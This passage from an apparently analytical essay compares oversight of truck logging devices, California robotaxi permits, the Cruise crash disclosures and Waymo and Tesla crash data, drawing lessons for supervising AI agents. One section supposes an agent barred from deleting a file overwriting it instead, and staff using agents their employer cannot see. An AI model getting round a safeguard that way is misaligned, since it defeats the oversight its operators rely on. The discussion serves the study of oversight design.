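Even a perfect experiment inside those 11 companies might not have predicted what happened at one-truck firms, because the device may work only if a manager reviews its data. Suppose trucks have 10,000 crashes a year, 4,000 in fleets where a manager reviews the data and 6,000 in trucks whose data nobody reviews. Suppose also that the device prevents 12 per cent of crashes in the managed fleets and none elsewhere. Researchers who study the managed fleets will correctly find a 12 per cent reduction. Applying that rate to every truck would give a forecast of 1,200 fewer crashes, but the true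 figure would be 480.

If s is the share of crashes in managed fleets, a is the reduction in those fleets, and b is the reduction elsewhere, the total reduction is s × a + (1 − s) × b. The forecaster wrongly assumes that b equals a.

A mandate falls even further short of expectations. If the managed fleets have already bought the device, it has already prevented the 480 crashes, and requiring everyone else to buy it prevents no more. If the unmanaged drivers also drive faster and crash 3 per cent more often, the mandate causes 180 extra crashes.

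FMCSA forecast 1,844 fewer crashes a year, far below the figure it would have reached by simply applying the 11.7 per cent reduction to all recordable crashes. The working paper's weekly average amounts to about 89,000 such crashes a year, and 11.7 per cent of that is more than 10,000. The agency's forecast was lower partly because many trucks already had recorders.

The inspection figures give a rough idea of how much the device could do without the rest of a large carrier's organisation. Before the mandate, inspectors found hours violations in 10.7 per cent of owner-operators' inspections and 0.85 per cent of large carriers'. Under strict enforcement the figures were 6 and 0.75 per cent, so the gap shrank by a little under half. Some owner-operators were exempt or had not yet complied, which would explain part of the remaining gap. Supervision may explain much of the rest, though the inspection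 data can't separate its effect from that of other differences between the firms.

Comparisons of large and small carriers can also mislead because large ones have staff to improve their records. FMCSA lets a carrier ask it to disregard certain crashes that were not the driver's fault. An earlier study by Scott and Balthrop, which Lockridge describes, found that one-truck carriers disputed 23 of 15,935 crashes, while carriers with more than 5,000 trucks disputed 763 of 8,291. Compared with counting all crashes, counting only at-fault crashes made large firms look 25 per cent safer relative to independent drivers but did not predict future crashes any better. A regulator that used such scores to find the most responsible operators would partly be rewarding carriers for disputing crashes.

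### False logs

The mandate also created a market for devices that help carriers cheat. Manufacturers certify their own ELDs, and carriers choose the devices that record their hours, so a manufacturer can attract customers by making its logs easy to alter.

In November 2026 FMCSA took 133 electronic logging devices off its approved list, the most it had ever removed at once. It revoked 121, and providers withdrew the other 12. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that the agency alleged some providers let carriers call a support line to erase driving time while the truck was on the road, and others uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour, because a faster truck appears to have spent less time driving over the same distance. FMCSA had revoked 38 devices in all of 2025,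 which was over 80 per cent more than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors*.

Larger carriers are under suspicion as well as owner-operators. CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026) describes sworn declarations by drivers at Extra Mile International, a carrier with 200 trucks, who said that its electronic logging device came with an editing service that routinely gave them extra hours. A company of that size is easy to identify and inspect, but inspecting its records achieves little if it can have them rewritten first.

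Wilkens (2026), in *Uncovering the ELD Software Security Gaps*, reports that dozens of registered devices may use the same underlying software, so revoking one may leave the same fault in products with other names. Since December 2025, FMCSA has checked new applications against its list of revoked devices, according to the trucking news site CDLLife, but it still does not require an independent test. Lockridge (2026), in *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*, explains that the American Trucking Associations, the industry's main trade group, now wants third-party certification like Canada's. Since April 2026, inspectors have also treated drivers more strictly, ordering them off the road if tampering has produced a false log, according to Overdrive's *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation* (2026).

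Scott and colleagues measured compliance by the violations inspectors found, so a well-forged log would have counted as legal. If some small carriers had already bought devices that hid their violations, illegal driving fell by less than the measured 43 per cent.

The newest study comes from the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, a group of inspectors and other officials. It combined inspections from three days in May 2026 with two years of carriers' crash records. *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that carriers cited for tampering had an estimated crash rate 55.7 per cent higher than other carriers. The alliance warns that this is only an association. Exhausted drivers may cause some of the extra crashes, but carriers that forge their logs probably neglect their brakes too, and the cited carriers' trucks did fail inspections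 more often.

### What would settle the question for AI agents

Some precautions for AI agents should be easier to pass on to small businesses than a truck carrier's practices, because they don't need a manager. A bin that lets users recover deleted files protects a one-person business much as it protects a bank. Reading the agent's log every morning is harder to pass on, because it takes time and someone who can recognise a mistake. A bank that used both precautions and had few failures might not know which one was responsible.

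Displacement could happen with agents too. An agent that cannot delete a file may overwrite it instead. If an employer's approval process is slow, staff may do the work with a personal agent that the employer can't see. A company that counted only deleted files would record an improvement in either case.

A developer is in the best position to test whether a precaution that works for large companies also works for small companies and private individuals. It could switch the precaution on for randomly chosen accounts in each group, all using the same version of an agent, and compare failures per task with and without it. The count should include kinds of harm that the precaution was not meant to prevent, and the developer should record whether anybody reviewed the agent's work. Some of the evidence, such as requests to restore files from backups, should come from a source that the operator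 cannot edit. A similar reduction in failures in all three groups would show that the precaution transfers. If failures fell only where somebody reviewed the work, small firms and consumers would need a substitute for the reviewer.

Such a trial would have to be large. If one task in 10,000 fails without the precaution, and the precaution prevents a fifth of failures, each group must perform about 7 million tasks, half with the precaution and half without, to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. A bank that gave its agent 1,000 tasks a day would need 19 years to perform that many. A developer could combine tasks from thousands of small businesses and finish within weeks, if the businesses noticed and reported their failures.

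## What robotaxi permits require operators to show and disclose

Makers of electronic logging devices certify their own products, and the federal government removes the bad ones later. California is stricter with driverless cars. A company needs the state's permission before it tests one on a public road, and again each time it wants to rely less on a human driver. This is close to what the operator-first view recommends, because a few identifiable companies have to show their evidence to an authority that can stop them.

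### Three permits and a second agency

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an automated car may drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may use it to carry passengers. Either agency can withdraw its permission.

The DMV issues three permits in a fixed order. The first requires a trained test driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The second allows testing with nobody in that seat. Under the testing rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the company may give members of the public rides at both stages but may not charge for them. The third permit, for deployment, lets the company sell rides, carry goods for payment, or sell and lease the cars.

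The California DMV announced the current rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A company must complete 50,000 test miles at each of the first two permit stages, or 100,000 in total, before a robotaxi can enter commercial service. For vehicles with a rated weight above 10,000 pounds, such as heavy driverless trucks, the requirement is 500,000 miles per stage, or a million in total. The law firm Covington notes that a company must also apply again before making any of seven kinds of change, such as operating on different days, and that these applications can require more test miles.

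These distances are too short to show that a car is safe. A car that has a particular failure once every 33,000 miles on average still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100,000 miles without it. A company would have to drive its cars about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that they have no more than one per 100 million miles. The mileage rule can keep out a company whose cars fail every few thousand miles, but the DMV needs other evidence about rare and serious failures.

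The financial requirement is also modest. A company must still be able to pay only $5 million in damages, the same sum Autoblog (2014) reported when California first issued testing rules. Cruise's settlement with the one pedestrian its robotaxi dragged exceeded that. General Motors could afford the settlement, but a start-up with the minimum cover might not have been able to.

The deployment permit also covers automated cars that a manufacturer sells to households. The deployment rules, in a second *Order to Adopt* from the California DMV, require the manufacturer to explain the system's limits to buyers, including people who buy the car second-hand. The manufacturer must prevent a car from driving itself until the owner has installed the available safety updates, and must tell owners that they may use the automation only while the manufacturer holds a valid permit. If the DMV suspended the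 permit, private owners would lose the use of the system along with any fleet. This supports the view that the developer's responsibility matters more than who owns the car. But the rules don't cover driver assistance, so a carmaker can sell it without any of the three permits.

### Safety cases

Because mileage is such weak evidence of safety, the 2026 rules also require a safety case with every application. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Unlike a test report, it has to explain why the tests are enough.

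A company that claims its car will not make an injury worse after a collision would have to show that the car detects when it has hit something, can determine whether a person may be underneath, and stays still if so. It might support each of these claims with simulations, tests with dummies, or records of earlier collisions. A reviewer can then look for cases the company has not addressed, such as the car misidentifying a frontal collision as a side impact.

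The DMV lists 14 topics that a safety case must cover, from maintenance to cybersecurity. One is how the company investigates incidents, finds their root causes and shares what it learns. Another is its system for managing safety, for which it must give examples of incidents it detected and what it did about them. So a company has to describe how it learns from incidents before it gets a permit, though a good description does not prove that its staff will follow the procedure when an incident occurs.

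The federal government asks for much less. Covington explains that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has encouraged companies for nearly a decade to submit voluntary safety self-assessments. NHTSA does not approve or comment on them, and companies have tended to send general product descriptions.

California's DMV will evaluate each safety case and may hire outside experts. It has a good deal of discretion, because the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". Some discretion seems unavoidable, as nobody can list in advance every way a car might fail. But the company chooses which evidence to present, and it knows its software far better than the reviewer does. A reviewer is more likely to find a weak argument than a hazard the company has not thought of.

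### What companies have to count

For years, the best-known public figures on automated cars in California were counts of disengagements, which were times when the technology failed and switched off or the test driver had to take over for safety. Each company reported its total and its test miles once a year, and the press often ranked companies by miles per disengagement.

How often test drivers took over from the software was a poor measure of safety. Suppose one company tests on quiet suburban streets and its drivers take over once in 20,000 miles, while another tests downtown and its drivers take over once in 5,000. The first looks four times as good even if the software is identical. Companies also had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. Worse, a company could improve its figure by telling test drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make testing more dangerous.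 The reports covered only testing, not cars carrying paying passengers.

The 2026 rules replace disengagements with events that are closer to what the public cares about:

- A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its share of the driving.
- A vehicle immobilisation is a stop in an active traffic lane after which a driverless car cannot continue, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely.
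- Hard braking may reveal that the car noticed a hazard late.
- Miles driven allow the DMV to turn the other counts into rates.

A company's reporting requirements depend on its permit and on whether its cars need a human driver. An applicant for a robotaxi deployment permit must submit its test miles and a year of data on collisions, hard braking and immobilisations. If a person must be ready to take over, the applicant reports system failures instead of immobilisations.

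Companies could still influence some of these numbers. A robotaxi that blocks a street for ten minutes and then continues on a remote assistant's advice does not seem to count as an immobilisation, because nobody had to retrieve or drive it. A developer could also tune its software to brake just below the reporting threshold, much as truck drivers may learn what sets off a camera. But the new measures are better than disengagements, mainly because most of them describe what the car did on the road and do not depend on how nervous the test driver was.

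Police can now also add to the record. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno saw a driverless car make an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours.

In *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026), the safety expert Phil Koopman said that even a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company. He saw some merit in the argument that keeping score could be enough to motivate a company, but said, "The point is what happens." A score might influence a company if the DMV used it to decide how many cars the company could run. The score would have to be a rate rather than a total, though. Officers can record only the violations they see, so a company that operates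 on heavily policed streets could collect more notices than a worse one elsewhere.

The rules also cover emergencies, when a driverless car can obstruct first responders. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. If officials close an area because of an emergency, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. When safety requires it, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, its operating area, its cars' speed and the weather they drive in.

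### What Cruise told its regulators

The Cruise case is the best-documented test of California's permits, though it took place under the older rules. At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, near Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco, a Nissan knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard but ran over her. After stopping, it tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour.

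Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly before the crash. The software then misclassified the car's own collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. Cruise published these findings in January 2024 and said it had updated the software.

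Cruise and General Motors also hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told the authorities. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. Their report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, is unusually frank about the firm's client.

Cruise's leaders spent the night trying to correct news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. Before they knew about the dragging, one executive proposed showing regulators a four-second clip in which the Cruise car did not appear. By 6.28 a.m. the staff had a 45-second video from nine camera angles that showed the whole incident. More than 100 employees heard about the dragging before Cruise met its regulators that day. Yet at 8.28 a.m. Cruise's head of government affairs sent the DMV's director a summary that left out the dragging, and promised to review the incident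 in detail "per our standard operating procedure". The lawyers did not establish that this executive knew about the dragging, although colleagues had mentioned it in a chat channel he belonged to.

The team that briefed the regulators decided to play the full video without explaining it. The table shows the outcome.

| Authority | What Cruise showed or said on 3 October | When it first received or clearly saw the full video |
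|---|---|---|
| DMV | A video whose ending officials say they did not see; no mention of the dragging | 13 October |
| NHTSA | A video whose ending failed to play; a written report that omitted the dragging | 3 October, later that day |
| CPUC | A telephone call that did not mention the dragging | 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials | The full video, without interruption; confirmation of the second movement when they asked | 3 October |

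The DMV and Cruise disagree about what Cruise showed at the first of these meetings, which they had arranged to discuss a larger fleet. According to the DMV, the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended recalled playing the full video over a poor internet connection, but one agreed with the DMV. Cruise's security staff examined the presenter's computer but could not settle the matter. Both accounts may be true if the picture froze before the end. Cruise employees recalled that when they showed the DMV a different video ten days later, an official asked what had happened to the nine-camera view. This suggests that the DMV had seen at least part of the full version.

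The lawyers considered the dispute about the video irrelevant, because nobody from Cruise told the DMV that the car had dragged a woman. One employee had heard that a colleague came out of the meeting saying something like "we dodged a bullet".

City officials saw the same video that afternoon without connection problems. They had Cruise replay it as many as half a dozen times and got a direct answer when they asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. Partly because of the difference in internet connection, the city and the DMV left their briefings that day with very different knowledge of the crash. The DMV eventually learned of the second movement from another government agency.

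### The suspension and the penalties

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with immediate effect and no end date. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites the cars' performance and the company's misrepresentation. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. CalMatters (2023) reported that the CPUC also suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers. The CPUC had approved an expansion of Cruise's driverless passenger service in August, in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). Within days of the suspension Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states too, and it later recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

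A real advantage of licensed operators is that a regulator can stop a whole fleet in one day, whereas no authority could stop every driver as careless as the Nissan's. But the DMV did not suspend Cruise until 22 days after the crash and 11 days after receiving the full video. Until then, Cruise could run driverless cars that might respond the same way to a similar collision. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning, the DMV could have acted about three weeks earlier.

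The fines were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. The CPUC demanded an explanation from Cruise in its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). Two CPUC employees declared that Cruise had never offered them the video, though a Cruise manager recalled offering it. Cruise proposed to pay $75,000. A CPUC judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information. Cruise agreed to pay the higher amount, which Claims Journal (2024) reported was the maximum penalty the commission could impose.

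At the federal level, NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise for leaving the dragging out of the crash reports due after one day and ten days. Cruise did not describe it in a crash report until 3 November. The company had to check all its earlier crash reports, and it added missing details to four of them. It also had to report regularly on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years.

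Two months later, Cruise admitted to the crime of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the terms of the agreement within three years. The three payments total about $2.1 million, far less than Cruise paid the pedestrian.

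That admission makes it harder to accept Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The law firm instead blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Its work was thorough, but it interviewed no regulators and its clients were the companies under scrutiny. SFist (2024) reported that the CPUC nevertheless relied on the firm's report and declined to conduct the independent investigation San Francisco's transport agency wanted. The judge reasoned that a settlement would free the commission's staff to oversee Cruise. Cruise made its admission to the prosecutors about five months later.

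The public knows about the four-second clip and the "dodged a bullet" remark because Cruise published the report. The company also replaced its chief executive, and nine other people left in December 2023 because of its response to the crash. By then, though, Cruise had lost its permits and faced several investigations, so it had strong reasons to be open. A regulator needs that openness right after a crash, when the company can still gain by keeping quiet.

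### Would the new rules have exposed the dragging?

The 2026 rules would have given the DMV more ways to request information, including a formal notice that requires a company to provide information about risky behaviour by its cars. But the DMV has to know what to ask about. Applicants for a deployment permit must submit copies of the crash reports they sent to NHTSA, so anything a company leaves out of its federal report will also be missing from the state's copy. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging.

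The rule on crash recorders has a similar gap. A deployed car must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. The Cruise car did its additional harm after the collision. Cruise had recorded that part anyway, but the rule would not have required it to.

A simple improvement would be to make companies upload the complete recording of every injury crash, from before the first impact until someone disables the car. Companies could still add an explanation, but the DMV would not depend on a screen-share or a manager's choice of clip.

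Cruise also had less control over what outsiders knew than many companies do. Bystanders looked under its car and firefighters lifted it off the pedestrian, so several people outside the company knew there had been a serious accident, even if they did not know how it had happened. When an AI agent makes a mistake inside a bank's computers, there may be no outside witness. A permit for such agents would need a source of information that the operator does not control, such as customer complaints or logs held by another company.

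### Waymo's freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow or stop all traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that safety problems had already halted Waymo's freeway rides in the state once earlier that year.

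The DMV found that the freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The testing rules define this as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep operating as before while the DMV investigates, so the department did not have to wait until somebody was hurt.

Dnistran's *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* reports that Waymo continued to offer rides on city streets. Restricting only highway driving is a more precise remedy than the DMV's halt to all of Cruise's driverless operation. A regulator that can only shut down a whole service may hesitate when the problem affects one kind of road, but if it can restrict driving on those roads alone, it can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

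By February 2026 Waymo had driven about 2,000 times the distance that California requires before deployment, yet its cars had a recurring problem with roadworks. Operators therefore still need supervision after they pass the permit tests. Judging whether the restriction was proportionate also requires knowing how often Waymo's cars entered work zones per freeway mile, and how often human drivers do.

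### States with lighter permitting

Carrier Atlas, a trucking trade site, describes California's system as more prescriptive than those of at least 26 other states that have welcomed automated vehicles. The difference has been greatest for trucks. California did not allow heavy automated vehicles on its roads until April 2026, so many California companies tested theirs in states such as Texas.

Lighter rules let a company start sooner and spend less on its application, but they also leave more to the company's judgement when something goes wrong. California's order did not cover Waymo's freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but Waymo suspended them within a week (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Cruise had also voluntarily stopped its driverless cars in Arizona and Texas. People in those states benefited from California's enforcement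 only because the companies chose to act there too. A company with less to lose, or one that did not operate in California, might have kept operating.

None of this proves that stricter permits prevent crashes. A fair test would compare the same company's cars, running the same software, in strict and lenient states, adjusting for differences in roads, weather and traffic. Cruise and Waymo both held California permits when their problems came to light, so the permits are easier to defend as a way to limit harm than as a guarantee against it.

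Strict rules can also shift the early risk to other states. A company must complete a million test miles before its driverless trucks can enter commercial service in California, but it may drive up to 800,000 of them in other states. It must give California the same reports on those miles that it would file for testing in the state. California regulators can therefore learn from failures in Texas, for example, and may have better records of them than Texas does.

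## How fleet-run driverless cars compare with privately driven automated cars

Regulators can use permits to keep bad operators off the road, but they need crash records to tell whether cars run by a company hurt fewer people than automated cars driven by their owners. The United States has collected these records for both groups since 2021. The most useful cover Waymo's robotaxis and privately owned Teslas with driver assistance. Tesla now runs robotaxis too, which helps separate the effect of having an operator from the practices of a particular company.

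### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, collects the records under its Standing General Order. In May 2026 the order named 106 companies, including carmakers, software suppliers and robotaxi operators. Private owners do not have to report anything (NHTSA, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a serious enough crash if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The 30-second window matters because a driver may take the wheel just before an impact that the software made likely. The duty begins when the company learns of the crash from any source, even an unverified news story. A company that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

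The threshold depends on the type of automation.

| Result of the crash | Driverless systems | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an inflated airbag, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs a tow, but none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, if it exceeds $1,000, or the automated car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved | Report by the middle of the next month | No report |

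The stricter rules also cover a car with a test driver on board if the developer intends the system to do all the driving eventually.

A company must report it when its robotaxi backs into a pole at 1 mile an hour, but nobody has to report the same crash in a family's car using driver assistance. NHTSA therefore expects about 5,425 reports a year on driverless systems and only 3,704 on driver assistance, although millions of cars have driver assistance. We can't tell from the raw totals which is safer.

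The current reporting thresholds took effect with the third amendment on 16 June 2025. The amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report the worst crashes and ended most duplicate reports. For cars with driver assistance, a tow-away alone no longer makes a crash reportable. Robotaxi companies no longer have to report many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit theirs. Crash counts from before and after the amendment are therefore not comparable.

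Records of crashes involving private cars have gaps, even for serious crashes. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a carmaker may never learn of a crash if the car does not transmit data and the owner does not complain. A carmaker whose cars transmit data will therefore report more crashes than one whose cars are equally dangerous but don't.

The order also does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it. When NHTSA sought to renew the order in 2026, it declined to add a mileage requirement. It said it had designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and could require mileage then.

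### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 per cent.

Those two figures give the crash counts. If the 55 crashes avoided are 94.8 per cent of the expected number (the unrounded percentage), the expected number is 55 ÷ 0.948, or about 58, and Waymo had three. The rates for each city imply that one was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco. Luck could not plausibly explain the gap, even though three is a small number. If the figure of 58 is right, the true reduction probably lies between 85 and 99 per cent, allowing for chance.

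Less severe outcomes were more common. By the same arithmetic, Waymo's cars were in about 183 crashes that injured anyone, against about 1,024 expected, and about 80 that set off an airbag in any vehicle, against about 437 expected. Both counts are 82 per cent lower than expected.

The comparison depends on the expected number of crashes. To estimate it, Waymo's researchers start by dividing the number of crashes police recorded in the counties where Waymo operates by the miles people drove there. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.

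They then adjust for location, because robotaxis spend more time than most cars on busy streets. Suppose human drivers crash four times per million miles downtown and once per million miles in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.6 crashes per million miles. If a robotaxi company does 70 per cent of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 3.1. A fleet that crashes 0.8 times per million miles is 50 per cent below the unadjusted average and 74 per cent below the adjusted benchmark. The adjustment is reasonable, but it can change the result a lot.

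The last step adjusts for crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure for injuries of any severity by 0.68. Without this step, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so the benchmark probably slightly understates how often human drivers have those crashes.

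Other choices could favour Waymo. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes people who are drunk, on the phone or driving an old car. But the age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, the fleet had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

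Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for a separate result on deaths. The comparison also excludes freeways, so it cannot be used to judge the freeway driving that California halted in November 2026.

Waymo's own staff did most of this work, and the company benefits from the result. But peer-reviewed journals have published the method, and anyone can download the data. Hiding injury crashes from NHTSA would also be a serious legal risk for a company. Cruise was fined for submitting incomplete reports about a crash that injured a pedestrian.

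### An outside check

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, published a separate analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers took a different approach to minor crashes, reading the federal reports on 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They could then compare robotaxi crashes with those in police records without guessing how many crashes people had failed to report.

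The three researchers answered yes or maybe for 159 of the crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The researchers may have misjudged some crashes, but for the two rates to be equal, they would have had to wrongly dismiss about 139 of the 308 other crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars.

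The reduction varied by city. It was 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent in San Francisco. (In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher, but on very few crashes.)

The choice of benchmark also matters most in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from the adjustment for place, since the institute's figure covers the whole urban area, including its quieter suburbs. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, which includes injuries too slight for most people to call the police. That is 47 per cent lower than even the institute's low benchmark, a comparison that is unfair to Waymo. So Waymo's advantage in San Francisco looks real, but the 90 per cent reduction in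 injury crashes it reports there is much less certain.

Almost half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, which makes the injury figures harder to interpret because there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which airbags inflated fell by about as much as crashes with injuries. This suggests that empty cars don't explain most of the difference in injuries.

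Teoh and colleagues made their own judgements, but they relied on Waymo for its mileage and crash descriptions. They could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. Cruise, for example, had 41 crashes of the same kind in driverless operation, but they had no usable mileage for it. The good results are therefore evidence about Waymo, and a fleet run by a less careful company could do much worse.

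### Privately driven Teslas

Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. With both, the owner remains responsible for the car. Tesla reported 135 crashes to NHTSA for March 2026, 207 for May, 209 for June and 236 for July, the most it had ever reported in a month (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*).

Part of the rise must come from greater use, since Tesla says miles driven with FSD on its newest hardware grew about 4.5-fold between 2024 and 2025. The federal records can't show how much of the rise this accounts for.

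Four of the July crashes killed seven people in all. In one, a Tesla being used for ride-hailing in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, turned left across the path of a motorcycle. The couple on the motorcycle and a passenger in the Tesla died. Tesla confirmed to NHTSA that driver assistance was on in all four cars, but withheld its descriptions of the crashes, the software version, and whether the system was meant to work on those roads.

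Similar cases followed. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that had stopped in live traffic lanes. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports the death of a school board member on Route 55. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) adds three fatal crashes from the same redacted records. The public knows what happened in many of these crashes only because journalists matched the unredacted details to police statements and local news.

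Driver assistance can be on during a crash without having caused it. In Texas, a Tesla ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Without Tesla's descriptions of the other crashes, outsiders cannot tell how many were like this one.

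In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether FSD breaks traffic laws, for example by ignoring signals. The investigation covers about 2.9 million cars, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. NHTSA is also examining whether the car gives its driver enough warning to respond, after reports that FSD had moved into an oncoming lane with little notice. Holding owners responsible for supervising a system makes sense only if they have time to correct it.

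### Tesla's statistics and its critics

In February 2026, Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles driven with FSD in the United States and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. That is 0.19 major collisions per million miles.

Tesla counts crashes in which its own car's airbags inflated. By that measure, Waymo's cars had 0.05 crashes per million miles, about a quarter of Tesla's rate. Waymo's rate rises to 0.29, about 50 per cent higher than Tesla's, when it includes crashes in which only another vehicle's airbags inflated. Even the comparison using Tesla's measure is unreliable, because most FSD miles are on highways, where there are usually fewer crashes per mile, and none of the Waymo miles are.

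In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims that FSD is many times safer than a human driver. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), draws on a Reuters investigation and makes four main statistical criticisms:

- Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with national crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow, which include many milder ones.
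- It compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older and lacks many safety features.
- It attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds.
- It relied on data the car transmits, and a severe crash can destroy the transmitter.

Tesla replies that its main comparison is between Teslas using FSD and Teslas driven manually, which it calls "the most direct and statistically valid comparison". This largely answers the first two criticisms, because both groups are Teslas and Tesla counts their crashes in the same way. It doesn't answer the third, because if a driver takes control ten seconds before a crash, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. Lost data could affect both groups, and would matter most if crashes with FSD were more likely to destroy the transmitter.

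Tesla says it reports more collisions to federal regulators because it has a large, connected fleet. REM copied this explanation onto an owners' forum in *FSD total miles driven safety stats website launched*. The explanation is fair, and NHTSA makes the same point about connected cars in general. Because Tesla collects data well, however, we should also expect more detail from it, but it withholds that detail.

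Tesla makes its fullest case in *Article 39*, a set of studies it prepared for European regulators. *Article 39* separates highways from three kinds of smaller road and compares Teslas running FSD with manually driven Teslas that have modern safety features. Major collisions were 40 to 69 per cent less frequent with FSD, with the smallest reduction on local streets.

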